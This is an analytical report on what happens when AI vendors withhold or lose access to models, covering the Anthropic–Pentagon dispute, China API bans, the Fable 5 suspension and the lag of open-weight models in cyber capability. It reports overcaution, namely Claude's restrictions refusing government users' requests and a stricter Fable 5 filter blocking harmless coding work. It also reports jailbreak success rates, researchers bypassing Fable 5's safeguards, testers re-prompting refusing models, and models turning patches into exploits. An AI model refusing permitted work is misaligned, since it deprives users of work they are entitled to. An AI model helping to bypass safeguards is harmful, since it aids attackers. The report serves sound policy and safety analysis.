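Rival suppliers were attracting interest before the handover. Stone reported in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (2026) that by early April generals, combatant commanders and investors were calling small defence AI start-ups. At the end of August the department added ChatGPT and Grok, xAI's model, to GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work.

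Michael said the change had gone well. He said troops who had tried newer versions of ChatGPT on Maven liked it "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. As a party to the dispute, he was hardly neutral, and he did not say which version of Claude they were comparing. Speed is also a poor guide to harm, since a fast model can still give wrong answers.

How the department sets up a model may matter more than who made it. One official told Vincent that some work took him four hours on government systems, but he could do it in 20 minutes at home with a Claude subscription he paid for himself. He complained that he could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect the platform to his inbox, but he did not blame its models.

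### Public reaction and the price of refusing

After OpenAI signed the deal, customers boycotted ChatGPT, at least one senior employee resigned, and chief executive Sam Altman apologized, calling the deal sloppy and opportunistic. The changes to the surveillance clause followed, and they are the clearest benefit traceable to Anthropic's refusal. The public could judge OpenAI's position against a rival's, and OpenAI moved towards the rival's position within days.

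The pressure did not last. Google's deal came only two months later, with weaker terms than OpenAI's, and drew less attention. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some colleagues did not know about the employees' letter against the deal, and thought the company was hoping people had moved on.

Fifteen groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic in its appeal, including employees of OpenAI and Google, retired military officers, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians. One brief backed the government. None of the rival companies whose employees signed had changed its contract to match Anthropic's position.

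The penalty for refusing was much larger than the contract. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million, so even a $2 billion loss would be ten times as much. Much of the loss comes from other customers, because a company that sells to the Pentagon has to keep Claude out of that work. Nolan notes that Google can now argue that refusing the same terms would expose it to serious legal and business risks. A refusal can encourage others to refuse too, as in the bidding example with nine other vendors, but this one also showed them the penalty they might face.

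### Two court rulings

The department had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company had to challenge them in different courts, with opposite results.

On August 27, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She also blocked the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order against contractors. According to the Northern District of California ruling, the government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Officials were also discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model in several sensitive areas. Lin added that nobody disputed the department's freedom to choose another vendor.

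On September 25 a panel of the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had ample reason to see a security risk in Claude. Anthropic's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation, holding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential. MeriTalk reported that in April the court had declined to suspend the designation while it heard the case, weighing what it called a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the military's needs in wartime.

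The two courts described the product differently. Lin found that the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could neither enforce them through the software nor see what the department did with Claude. She also noted that when Claude refused requests from a federal health agency in 2025, the agency was using the ordinary commercial version rather than the one built for national security work. If her account is right, Anthropic's two limits depended entirely on the department's willingness to honor them.

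For now, the military and its contractors may not use Claude in defence work, but contractors can use it for other business. The administration did not entirely agree about Anthropic. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the blacklist in early September after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

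On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. If the panel's ruling stands, any company that refuses a term the Pentagon calls essential risks losing both its own contract and its place in every other contractor's defence work.

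### Replacement and harm in the Anthropic case

The refusal affected two kinds of use, which need separate estimates. The first is work Claude was already doing with Anthropic's consent, such as reading intelligence and helping to rank targets. The second is the surveillance and autonomous weapons that Anthropic would not support.

If Michael's figure is right, r for the permitted work was about 0.9 in September and rising towards 1. The remaining tenth was still running on Claude, so there is no sign that any use disappeared. But his figure may hide some losses, since an official could count a task as "transitioned" when a unit had given it up. Anthropic did not regard this work as harmful, so a high r here was not a failure from its point of view. The important question is whether the new models make more mistakes than Claude did, which only the military could know.

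For the refused uses, k is probably near 1. The department had ruled out Anthropic's strict contract, so Google's loose contract has to be compared with Claude under "any lawful use," terms that would have given Anthropic no more say than Google. Comparing Google's contract with the strict one would wrongly put k well above 1. The value could be somewhat higher than 1 if Claude's training would have made it refuse tasks that other models accept, and lower for any work that goes to OpenAI under its amended clause.

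Several vendors have agreed to all lawful uses, so r is also close to 1, at least in what the contracts allow. The only clear reduction in harm comes from the delay before another model was working on classified networks. Until then, the department had no frontier model there that it could use for these purposes without breaking an agreement. If the delay lasted three months, and r and k are both 1, harm over two years falls by 3/24, or 12.5 percent. If the department ignored the limits on Claude in the meantime, harm does not fall.

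Of the two refused uses, mass surveillance would account for most of any present harm, because it is already technically feasible with purchased data. A Google researcher told Nolan that current language models are too slow and too large to run inside something like a drone, so for now there is little autonomous-weapons use to withdraw or replace. The dispute over weapons was mostly about the terms of later contracts.

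Because direct harm changed so little, whether the refusal did any good depends on its indirect effects. OpenAI's amended clause and the public argument over surveillance law count in its favour. The warning to other vendors counts against it, as does the department's move from one supplier to several, which makes any future refusal easier to ignore. The refusal did not cause all of that move, though. Michael called the reliance on a single model a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, and the department had given Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements of the same size by the end of July 2025.

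A joint refusal by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI might have had a different outcome, since the department spent months installing a new model on its classified networks even with several willing sellers. But Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests he might have tried to compel one of them.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing a huge number of recorded Palestinian phone calls in Microsoft's Azure cloud. On September 25 Microsoft announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Brad Smith, who in 2020 had warned against leaving markets to less careful sellers, made the announcement. Microsoft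 kept its other business with the ministry, including cybersecurity. According to the Guardian, this was the first known case of a US technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military since the war in Gaza began.

The data had apparently gone by then. The Guardian reported that the unit moved as much as 8,000 terabytes out of a data centre in the Netherlands within days of the first article, about seven weeks before Microsoft acted. Its sources said the unit planned to transfer the recordings to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military confirmed this. A well-equipped customer can move that much data without great difficulty, in about a week over a connection of 100 gigabits per second.

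So for storage, r was probably close to 1, and the newspaper article, not Microsoft's decision, prompted the move. The AI services may have been harder to replace. If analysts had built search or translation tools around Microsoft's software, they would have had to rebuild them elsewhere, and nobody outside the unit knows whether they did or how long it took.

If the recordings went to Amazon, k is about 1, because the same analysts would be searching the same calls with a similar product. If no other cloud company had taken them, the unit might have had to fall back on its own servers. According to the Guardian, those servers had too little capacity for the project, so some of the surveillance would then have stopped. As with the Pentagon, a second company's refusal would have achieved more than the first's.

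But Amazon may not be free to refuse. In October 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that Project Nimbus, the cloud contract that Amazon and Google share with the Israeli government, forbids both companies from suspending service even if they believe the government has broken their terms. Microsoft's decision could indirectly take away later vendors' option to withdraw if it leads other governments to ask for the same clause.

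Microsoft learned mainly from journalists how its customer was using Azure. It said its review had relied on its own business records and had not examined the customer's content. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude, and Google has no veto over what the Pentagon does with Gemini. A vendor that stays in classified work to restrain its customer may therefore never find out whether it has succeeded. The buyers hold the logs that would show which searches and strikes relied on which model, how often the model was wrong, and whether any of this changed after a switch to a new supplier.

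## Usage data: what customers did when access to a model was cut off

There is more public data on business customers than on armies. Some customers send their requests through platforms that publish traffic figures, and others pay through a company that publishes anonymized spending totals. Such data exists for June 2026, when Anthropic suspended its two newest models for eighteen days. For two earlier cut-offs, both aimed at China, most of the evidence is about what rival sellers offered rather than what customers did.

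### OpenAI's block on China in 2024

ChatGPT has never been available in China, but Chinese companies had built products on OpenAI's models through its API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model. In late June 2024, OpenAI told developers that it would start blocking this traffic on July 9. The block covered mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia and Iran, according to the technology reporter Cheyenne Dong.

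Chinese AI companies made competing offers within days. Alibaba promised developers 22 million free tokens (the pieces of text that models process and vendors charge for), Zhipu offered 150 million, and Baidu said it would match a customer's OpenAI usage. Dou (2024) reported in *Alibaba, Baidu, Other Chinese AI Firms Rush to Fill Gap* that nearly ten developers besides Alibaba announced discounted migration services.

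These offers show that rivals had spare capacity and wanted the customers, which makes a high replacement rate r plausible, but they do not show how many customers moved. Chinese vendors were already fighting a price war, so they might have given away some of the free tokens anyway. Some customers also had no immediate need to switch. Chinese developers who used overseas servers noticed no effect at first, according to Caixin Global's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024).

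### Anthropic's ownership rule in 2025

In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies anywhere in the world from using its models if they were more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from China or other unsupported regions. It already refused customers based in those regions, but some had kept using its models through foreign subsidiaries. Anthropic feared that these customers would build products that ended up serving hostile armies and intelligence services. An executive put the lost revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars," according to RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*.

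Zhipu released a toolkit for moving from Claude to its GLM-4.5 model within hours of Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled firms, and included 20 million free tokens, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*. This offer doesn't show how many customers switched. Analysts expected the ban to have little effect on AI development in China, according to KrASIA's *Anthropic’s China ban seen as low impact* (2025). Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who had worked in China for 15 years, told AFP that the commercial effect might be modest because the affected companies were already choosing Chinese models. If he is right, much of the replacement happened before the ban.

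Some Chinese companies kept using Claude through subsidiaries and intermediaries, and Anthropic tightened its enforcement, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*.

Continued use of this kind distorts any estimate of r. Suppose a ban targets 100 units of use, 40 continue despite it, and Chinese models replace 54 of the other 60. The replacement rate, r, is 54/60, or 0.9. An analyst who assumed all 100 units had stopped would get 0.54 and conclude that 46 units had disappeared, when only 6 had.

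The harm ratio k may well have been below 1 for the use that did move to other models. Anthropic was worried about military and intelligence applications, where a weaker model is less useful. If the Chinese replacements were less capable than Claude, each unit of replacement use would have done less of that harm, regardless of which requests the models refused.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

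Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

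The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including competitors', could find the same software flaws. Some US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

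This withdrawal was involuntary, which in one respect makes it a better test of replacement. Anthropic had just launched Fable 5 and wanted to keep selling it, so the timing did not depend on opposition to the product, as it often does when a vendor chooses to leave.

But the suspension was a weak test in other ways. Customers had only had Fable 5 for three days, so few could have come to depend on it. Anthropic also said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that all its other models would stay available, so many customers could go back to Opus 4.8, the Claude model they had been using the week before. Use that moved to another Claude model does not count towards r.

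### What happened on OpenRouter

Press reports of a surge towards Chinese models relied on data from OpenRouter, an American service that lets customers switch between more than 400 AI models. Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* reported that Chinese models processed 25 trillion tokens on the platform in the last week of June. That was more than double the figure for the end of May, and 78 percent more than American models processed. These totals cover all OpenRouter users, not just the US firms mentioned in the headline.

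*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an online study of OpenRouter's data, gives weekly figures for June and concludes that GLM, the model family made by Zhipu (now called Z.ai), took the share that Anthropic lost. The figures count only prompt tokens, the text that users send to a model. The last column below sums the study's shares for Z.ai, DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent.

| Week of June 2026 | All traffic, trillions of tokens | Anthropic | Z.ai | Five Chinese vendors |
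|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 | 19.1% | 0% | 66.8% |
| 9–15 | 29 | 20.7% | 0% | 67.6% |
| 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 67.2% |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 65.8% |

The five Chinese vendors' combined share hardly changed. Z.ai's gains mostly coincided with losses by other Chinese companies and Google. Vendors outside the study's list gained almost 5 percentage points over the month, so even if all of them were Chinese, the total Chinese share would have risen by only about 4 points.

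Usage of the five vendors' models rose from about 16 trillion tokens in the first week of June to 20 trillion in the second and 21 trillion in the last. Most of that increase came by the end of the second week, the week the suspension began.

Daily figures also cast doubt on whether customers rushed from Fable 5 to Z.ai. Z.ai's models handled about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, so the zeros in the table are wrong and its share was 1 or 2 percent. On the Saturday, Sunday and Monday after the suspension, they handled 42, 36 and 50 billion. Traffic jumped to 262 billion on Tuesday, June 16, when Z.ai's new GLM-5.2 appeared on the platform, and to 600 billion the next day. It later settled at around 330 billion.

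The timing suggests that the new model, GLM-5.2, was the cause rather than the suspension. The suspension may still have helped GLM-5.2, because developers who had just lost Fable 5 may have been more willing to try it. Some experts said that the curbs on Anthropic and the delayed release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had increased demand for GLM-5.2, according to The Standard's *A new inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic*.

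Fable 5 was probably too small a product to account for much of the shift. In the month after it returned, it made up only 6 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, according to *Cracks in the AI Thesis* by Ramp, a company that tracks business spending. Six percent of Anthropic's 6 trillion weekly tokens on OpenRouter is about 0.36 trillion, while Z.ai's weekly traffic grew by about 1.7 trillion. Even if every Fable 5 user had moved to GLM-5.2, they would have supplied only about a fifth of that growth. This limit is rough, since Ramp's customers differ from OpenRouter's and Fable 5 may have been more popular in its first days.

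We cannot estimate r from these figures. DeepSeek's weekly traffic alone fell by about 1 trillion tokens between the last two weeks of June, nearly three times the estimated use of Fable 5. The data would therefore look much the same whether other sellers had replaced all of Fable 5's use or none of it.

### Price and the return of access

American companies had begun moving to Chinese models months before the suspension. In the first half of 2025, Chinese models accounted for 4.5 percent of the tokens these companies used on OpenRouter, CNBC reported. From the week of February 8, 2026, the figure stayed above 30 percent and at times reached 46 percent. In the week before the suspension, the four most-used models on the platform were all Chinese, according to *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026).

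The companies that explained their decision mostly cited cost. Lindy, a San Francisco start-up whose AI assistants manage email and calendars, moved all its traffic from Anthropic to DeepSeek in June. In NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026), its founder, Flo Crivello, called this a "very simple business decision" because DeepSeek was ten times cheaper and Anthropic had been costing Lindy more than its payroll. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase also moved much of its work to Chinese models because fees were rising. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens, about fourteen times the $3.48 that DeepSeek charged for V4 Pro.

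A new model can draw users even when access to another hasn't been cut off. The research organization RAND used website traffic from 135 countries and found that the global market share of language models from China rose from 3 to 13 percent in the two months after DeepSeek launched R1 in January 2025. That 10-percentage-point rise is larger than any change on OpenRouter that the suspension could explain.

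The Chinese share did not fall back when Fable 5 returned. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* reports a share well above CNBC's earlier range. If companies had switched only because Fable 5 was missing, some should have switched back. A lasting shift fits the price explanation better, though some customers may have tried a Chinese model because of the suspension and then kept it because it was cheap.

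Fable 5 was also less attractive when it came back. A stricter filter blocked more harmless coding requests, and subscribers faced new usage limits. Ramp found that businesses spent about a third more on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model, which cost half as much per token. Weak demand for Fable 5 in July is thus poor evidence that the suspension drove its customers away permanently.

Anthropic did not visibly lose business customers either. The share of US businesses paying it rose by 1.4 percentage points in June to 42.4 percent, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, and had reached 43.8 percent by August. Financial Times figures quoted by the software developer Simon Willison put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July, though it might have grown faster without the suspension.

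The cut-off could still have affected usage indirectly, by making customers fear another one. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Reuters that developers increasingly saw a risk in relying only on closed American models. A company with that worry might switch models even for work that had never used Fable 5, or it might just add a second supplier. Poe Zhao, who writes a newsletter on Chinese technology, expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement."

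### What traffic and spending data miss

OpenRouter attracts people who want to switch models easily, so its users don't represent AI customers in general. Ramp uses payments to OpenRouter and similar services as a rough measure of who might be using Chinese or open-weight models. In June, 5.8 percent of the businesses that paid for AI used such services. They spent a median of $248 per employee on AI that month, compared with $10.59 for the typical AI buyer, and 93.2 percent of them also paid Anthropic. These companies may need to change little more than their settings to send a task to a different model, whereas the Pentagon needed months to move its classified work off Claude.

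The platform is also small relative to the whole market. SUFE's *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* put OpenRouter's traffic at about 3 trillion tokens a day in early 2026, compared with 140 trillion a day in China. OpenRouter's figures leave out subscriptions and direct contracts with vendors. They also leave out use by companies that run open-weight models themselves, so the use of Chinese models could be higher than the platform's data suggest.

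Token counts do not measure work reliably either. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens where GPT-5.5 used 16,000. A customer who moved a task from GPT-5.5 to GLM-5.2 would appear to use over 160 percent more AI while getting the same amount done. The count would barely change for a customer who moved from Opus 4.8, which used 41,000 tokens.

Ramp's data have nearly the opposite weakness. Ramp counts a company as an Anthropic customer if it pays Anthropic anything, so the data would show no change if a company moved 90 percent of its work to DeepSeek but kept a few Claude subscriptions.

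OpenRouter could produce a much better estimate from its own account records. It could measure how much of the work that accounts did with Fable 5 between June 9 and 12 went to older Claude models, went to other vendors, or stopped. Accounts that had never tried Fable 5 could serve as a comparison group, which would separate the effect of the suspension from the general excitement about GLM-5.2.

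### Whether the replacements had weaker safeguards

The Chinese models that gained users refuse less. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek and American models with publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's models gave harmful answers in 95 to 100 percent of tests and the American models in 5 to 12 percent, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

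GLM-5.2 had a similar weakness a year later. The non-profit SaferAI found that it refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in its tests, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the hacking benchmark on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. NIST (2026) judged GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models, but warned that people who run an open-weight model themselves can still get around its safeguards.

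If a harmful answer from DeepSeek were as dangerous as one from an American model, the CAISI results would put k for such requests between about 8 and 20. But a weaker model's answers may do less damage. CAISI and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 never ran arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, on any of 41 test tasks. The most capable closed models averaged 20 successes with their safeguards off. If a weaker model's answers did only a tenth of the damage, k would fall to between 0.8 and 2.

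The effect on harm also depends on who switched. A start-up that moves its email assistant to DeepSeek probably does no more harm than before, although it may have new problems with data security or reliability. Someone who wanted help with a cyberattack already had a reason to prefer a model that refused less, and could have downloaded one before June 2026, so the suspension probably moved few such people. For most of the use that changed vendors, k was therefore likely close to 1, and H was already small.

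### Whether cut-offs speed up rivals

Some Chinese executives welcomed the loss of American competition. When OpenAI announced its block in 2024, Zhou Hongyi, chairman of the security company 360, said the block would help the local industry grow faster. He had an interest in saying so, because 360 had its own language model. The company's shares rose 6.9 percent that day, and those of the AI developer iFlytek rose 7.8 percent. Investors evidently expected both companies to benefit, but a higher share price speeds up development only if a company can use it to raise money or attract staff.

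Z.ai began to roll out GLM-5.2 the day after the Commerce Department's order, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*. Z.ai must have trained the model beforehand, so the June 2026 suspension cannot have led to its development. Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30 percent the following Monday, but investors were reacting to the new model as well as to Anthropic's trouble.

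A rival may earn less from extra traffic than one would expect from the token counts. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets any hosting company run the model and charge for it, so some of the revenue from new American users could have gone to American hosts. The gains on OpenRouter were also small relative to demand inside China, where Chinese developers would have had a large market anyway.

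Governments may have responded more strongly than companies. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group said the order was the first time a government had made a developer restrict a model by nationality. He expected other governments to reconsider which suppliers they could depend on. South Korea was already funding a competition to build Korean-language models, so the suspension at most strengthened an existing policy. A vendor's voluntary withdrawal might alarm foreign governments less if they believed they would not lose access themselves.

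Cutting off access can also slow rivals that have been training their own models on the answers of the vendor's stronger model. This practice, called distillation, costs much less than developing the same abilities independently. Anthropic's ownership rule should have made distillation harder for Chinese companies. But in June 2026, nine months after the rule took effect, Anthropic told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had collected tens of millions of exchanges with Claude through thousands of fake accounts.

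## Capability measurements: how long rivals take to match what one developer withholds

When a developer withholds a new model, no customers leave, so traffic and spending data cannot show the effect of its decision. Withholding delays access to the capability by at most D, the time until another developer offers the same capability.

For misuse, the first open-weight model to catch up usually matters more than the first closed one. A closed model runs only on its developer's own servers, so the developer can still monitor users, ban them and withdraw the model. An open-weight developer permanently gives up those options when it publishes the weights.

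### Calculating the lag

Researchers measure the delay by giving open and closed models the same tests and comparing release dates. For a score s,

lag(s) = date the first open-weight model reached s − date the first closed model reached s

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, and the model scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the first publicly available closed model to reach that score, on September 1, 64 days earlier. Customers could use K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service from October 23, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026), so the lag was 52 days for anyone who did not need the weights.

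The result depends heavily on the score chosen. Claude Fable 5 passed 323 on June 9. If K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to pass that score, the lag was 148 days. On this measure, withholding Fable 5 in June would have delayed access by almost five months, but withholding Fable 5.1 in September would have delayed it by only two.

Other estimates of the general lag fall in the same range. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI put it at about three months (*Open-weight models*). Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average of four months from January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an estimate of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. That length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means they could handle tasks about 1.74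 times as long as open models could (2^(4.4/5.5)).

Such figures can mislead in both directions. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, making it look closer to the frontier than it is. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and gives a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. But Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached a score earlier with models they had not released. Most measured lags come from models that rivals could query and learn from. A model that almost nobody outside the company can use should take longer to copy, though rivals still learn from its announcement that the result is possible.

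### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI made the first well-known attempt to withhold a language model. On February 14, 2019, it described GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version less than a tenth of that size. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared people would use them to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released two larger versions in May and August and studied the risks between releases.

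On August 22, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, posted their own full-size model, 189 days after OpenAI's announcement. They had rebuilt the training data from OpenAI's description, and they estimated that the computing would cost about $50,000. OpenAI released the original on November 5, so a free substitute was available for the last 75 days that OpenAI withheld its model.

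Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he would release his own copy on July 1, but he dropped the plan after talking to OpenAI and others. This would have extended the delay only if everyone else working on a replication had also been persuaded to stop.

When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The harm H was probably small all along, since misuse did not visibly surge after November either, but the delay could instead have given people time to prepare. In a 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI said its caution with GPT-2 had been outsized relative to the system's apparent power, and that it now preferred to learn from deploying each system before building the next.

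### Claude Mythos Preview and its rivals

The harm was easier to foresee in 2026, because the skill that let Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview find software flaws would also help an attacker. Willison (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* that when Anthropic announced the model on April 7, it had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

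Anthropic gave access to companies whose software or networks many people depend on. Its launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also set aside $100 million in usage credits, according to *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026).

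Anthropic's lead over other closed developers lasted a few weeks at most. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that in April, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had ever seen.

Open-weight models took longer. AISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, on 70 tasks that each required a specific skill, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher. It did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole computer networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in these simulations as a closed model released almost seven months before it. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

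GLM-5.2 had caught up only with the models of the previous winter, before the April jump. CAISI judged it probably the best open-weight model for cyberattacks at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Some observers nevertheless concluded that restricting Mythos had become pointless, including Uren (2026) in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published on June 26. A month later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent in a joint British and American assessment, while leading US models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

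Open-weight models still trailed closed ones in the autumn. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) combined several tests into one index for Epoch AI. When they published the result on October 16, Moonshot had not yet released the weights of K3.1 Pro, and the leading open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. It scored at the level closed models had reached in March or April.

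AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports similar results for the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic had given selected organizations access to Mythos 5 in June, so the lag was about five months. If Mythos 5 is at least as capable as Mythos Preview, open-weight models took no more than seven months to match the model that Anthropic withheld in April. Uren was right about the trend, but about four months early.

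Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Later tests support the lower end of that range.

The delay lasted seven months because every frontier developer kept its weights private, for commercial reasons as well as for safety, so Anthropic does not deserve all the credit. OpenAI had its own model in April, and if it had published the weights, Anthropic's restraint would have delayed rivals very little.

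Withholding Mythos Preview also did not make the later replacement more harmful, though leaving an existing market can have that effect. An attacker who downloaded K3.1 Pro in November could have done so whether or not Anthropic had sold its own model in April. The replacement cancels the benefit of withholding from November on, but does not turn it into a loss.

The open-weight models have a higher harm ratio k for people who intend to misuse them. Their safeguards barely hindered AISI's testing, and when DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers just asked again. The models also cost less to run. One long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, although V4-Pro was the weakest of these models on the simulated networks.

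### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic's roughly 50 initial partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in less than two months, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company added about 150 organizations on June 2. Security teams can now apply for one of three levels of access, according to Anthropic (2026).

Defenders would have found many of these flaws in an open release too, but attackers would have been looking at the same time. The head start helps only if defenders repair a flaw before an attacker finds it. After defenders find a flaw, someone has to write a fix, the software maker has to ship it, and users have to install it.

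A fix can help attackers, because open-source projects often publish the changed code before users get the update, and anyone who reads it can work out what was wrong. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), GLM-5.3 turned such fixes to Firefox into working attacks for six releases. Each attack cost about $1,000 to develop and needed only one click from the victim. Once attackers have models like this, a software maker that takes weeks to ship its fixes may lose much of what the head start gained.

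By late October people were talking of a "Black October," after a wave of critical flaws that included one in the software platform GitLab. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) thought that patching of the internet had sped up, and he took reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign that the system was working. But the teams may have had more flaws than they could handle. The number of disclosed flaws doesn't show which reading is right, because it rises both when defenders do well and when software is less secure than anyone had thought.

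Repairs made during a delay can add to the harm it prevents. If misuse of the withheld model would have done 10 units of harm a month, a seven-month delay prevents 70 units. If repairs made in that time also reduce later harm by a fifth, they prevent another 48 units over the following two years. These numbers are guesses, and nobody has published the figures needed to replace them, above all the share of flaws that defenders repaired before attackers had an equally capable model.

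### Moonshot's partial restraint

Moonshot limited the hacking ability of K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights. It had noticed the model getting better at finding and exploiting flaws as training continued, although nobody had tried to teach it to hack. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

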